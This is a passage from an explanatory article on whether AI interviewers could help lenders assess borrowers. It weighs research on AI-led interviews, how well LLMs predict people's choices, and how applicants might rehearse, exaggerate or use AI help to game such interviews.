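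No published trial appears to have randomly assigned loan applicants to human or AI interviewers. A trial by Innovations for Poverty Action gives some of 1,200 small-business owners in Tanzania access to a voice chatbot that explains credit but does not assess them for a lender. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment in which AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts. Debt collection depends on persuading borrowers to pay, so the result is weak evidence of how well an AI could question them.

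Call centre hiring suits an AI interviewer unusually well. The job is talking to strangers by telephone, so the interview is partly a sample of the work, whereas a loan applicant can describe a business fluently and still run it badly. A call centre also finds out within weeks whether a new employee turned up and stayed, while a lender may wait years to see whether a loan goes bad. Jabarian says in the podcast that only about 30% of the interview questions were open-ended and that current AI would probably do less well in more sophisticated conversations.

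But some of a loan officer's questions are just as routine. At the American bank that Agarwal and Hauswald studied, only branch applicants had to explain why their documents didn't match their credit reports. An AI interviewer could ask online applicants such questions too, and the answers would add to what the bank knew even if the AI learned nothing about the applicants' character.

Predicting what a borrower will do when money runs short is harder. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour on general subjects. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and a language model tried to predict their answers.

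The model scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most popular answer would have scored 40.7%. The transcripts did help the model identify people's personality types, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. In 85% of the wrong predictions they examined, the researchers found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

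A lender could have the same problem if its AI asked only general questions. The lender might learn that a shop owner is conscientious but not whether she would pay her staff or the bank first. The interviewer in this study had no advance information about the dilemmas, but a lender knows which decision matters and can have its AI ask about it directly. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an earlier study in which AI interviews about investing in shares did predict people's choices in a survey eight months later.

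### Rehearsed answers

Unlike a borrower who needs money, the research participants also had little reason to lie. Being less afraid of judgement might help M. admit that he is overdrawn, but it might also make it easier for another borrower to invent a second job. Job applicants already exaggerate. *Better Together* cites a survey in which 60% of job seekers admitted claiming sought-after skills they did not have.

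Consistent questions make this easier, because applicants can tell one another what to expect. They can also get help during the interview. Jabarian mentions in the podcast that someone could wear glasses with an AI in them, and says PSG takes the threat of such fraud very seriously. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on campus partly to stop students from using AI to write their answers. This precaution would remove much of the convenience of a remote interview.

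Once AI help is easy to get, most applicants may feel they have to use it. In a newer version of their study of loan requests, Cong and colleagues model borrowers who decide whether to use ChatGPT and lenders who adjust to the requests they receive. In the model's only stable outcome, every borrower uses ChatGPT, even though this leaves lenders with less soft information than before.

The bank in the earlier worked example can tolerate some coaching, but not much. Its interviews are useful because 90% of the applicants who would repay make a good impression, compared with 30% of those who would default. If coaching raised that 30% to 60%, the bank would gain nothing by lending to applicants who made a good impression, even if interviews were free. If interviews cost 2 per applicant, it would start losing money at about 43%. A cheaper AI interview could therefore stay worthwhile with more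 deception than a loan officer's, as long as it was equally good at telling the two groups apart before any coaching.

Applicants may also change their answers once they know how a machine scores them. The PSG experiment did not test this, because applicants knew that a person would judge the interview. If software gave higher scores for more exchanges, for example, applicants would have a reason to keep talking even with nothing to add, and the number of exchanges would become less useful for choosing between applicants.

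An interviewer can make rehearsal less useful by asking for details that someone can check. It could ask M. who offered him the second job, and the credit union could call that employer with his permission. A coached applicant might describe an invented job convincingly, but the employer would not confirm it.
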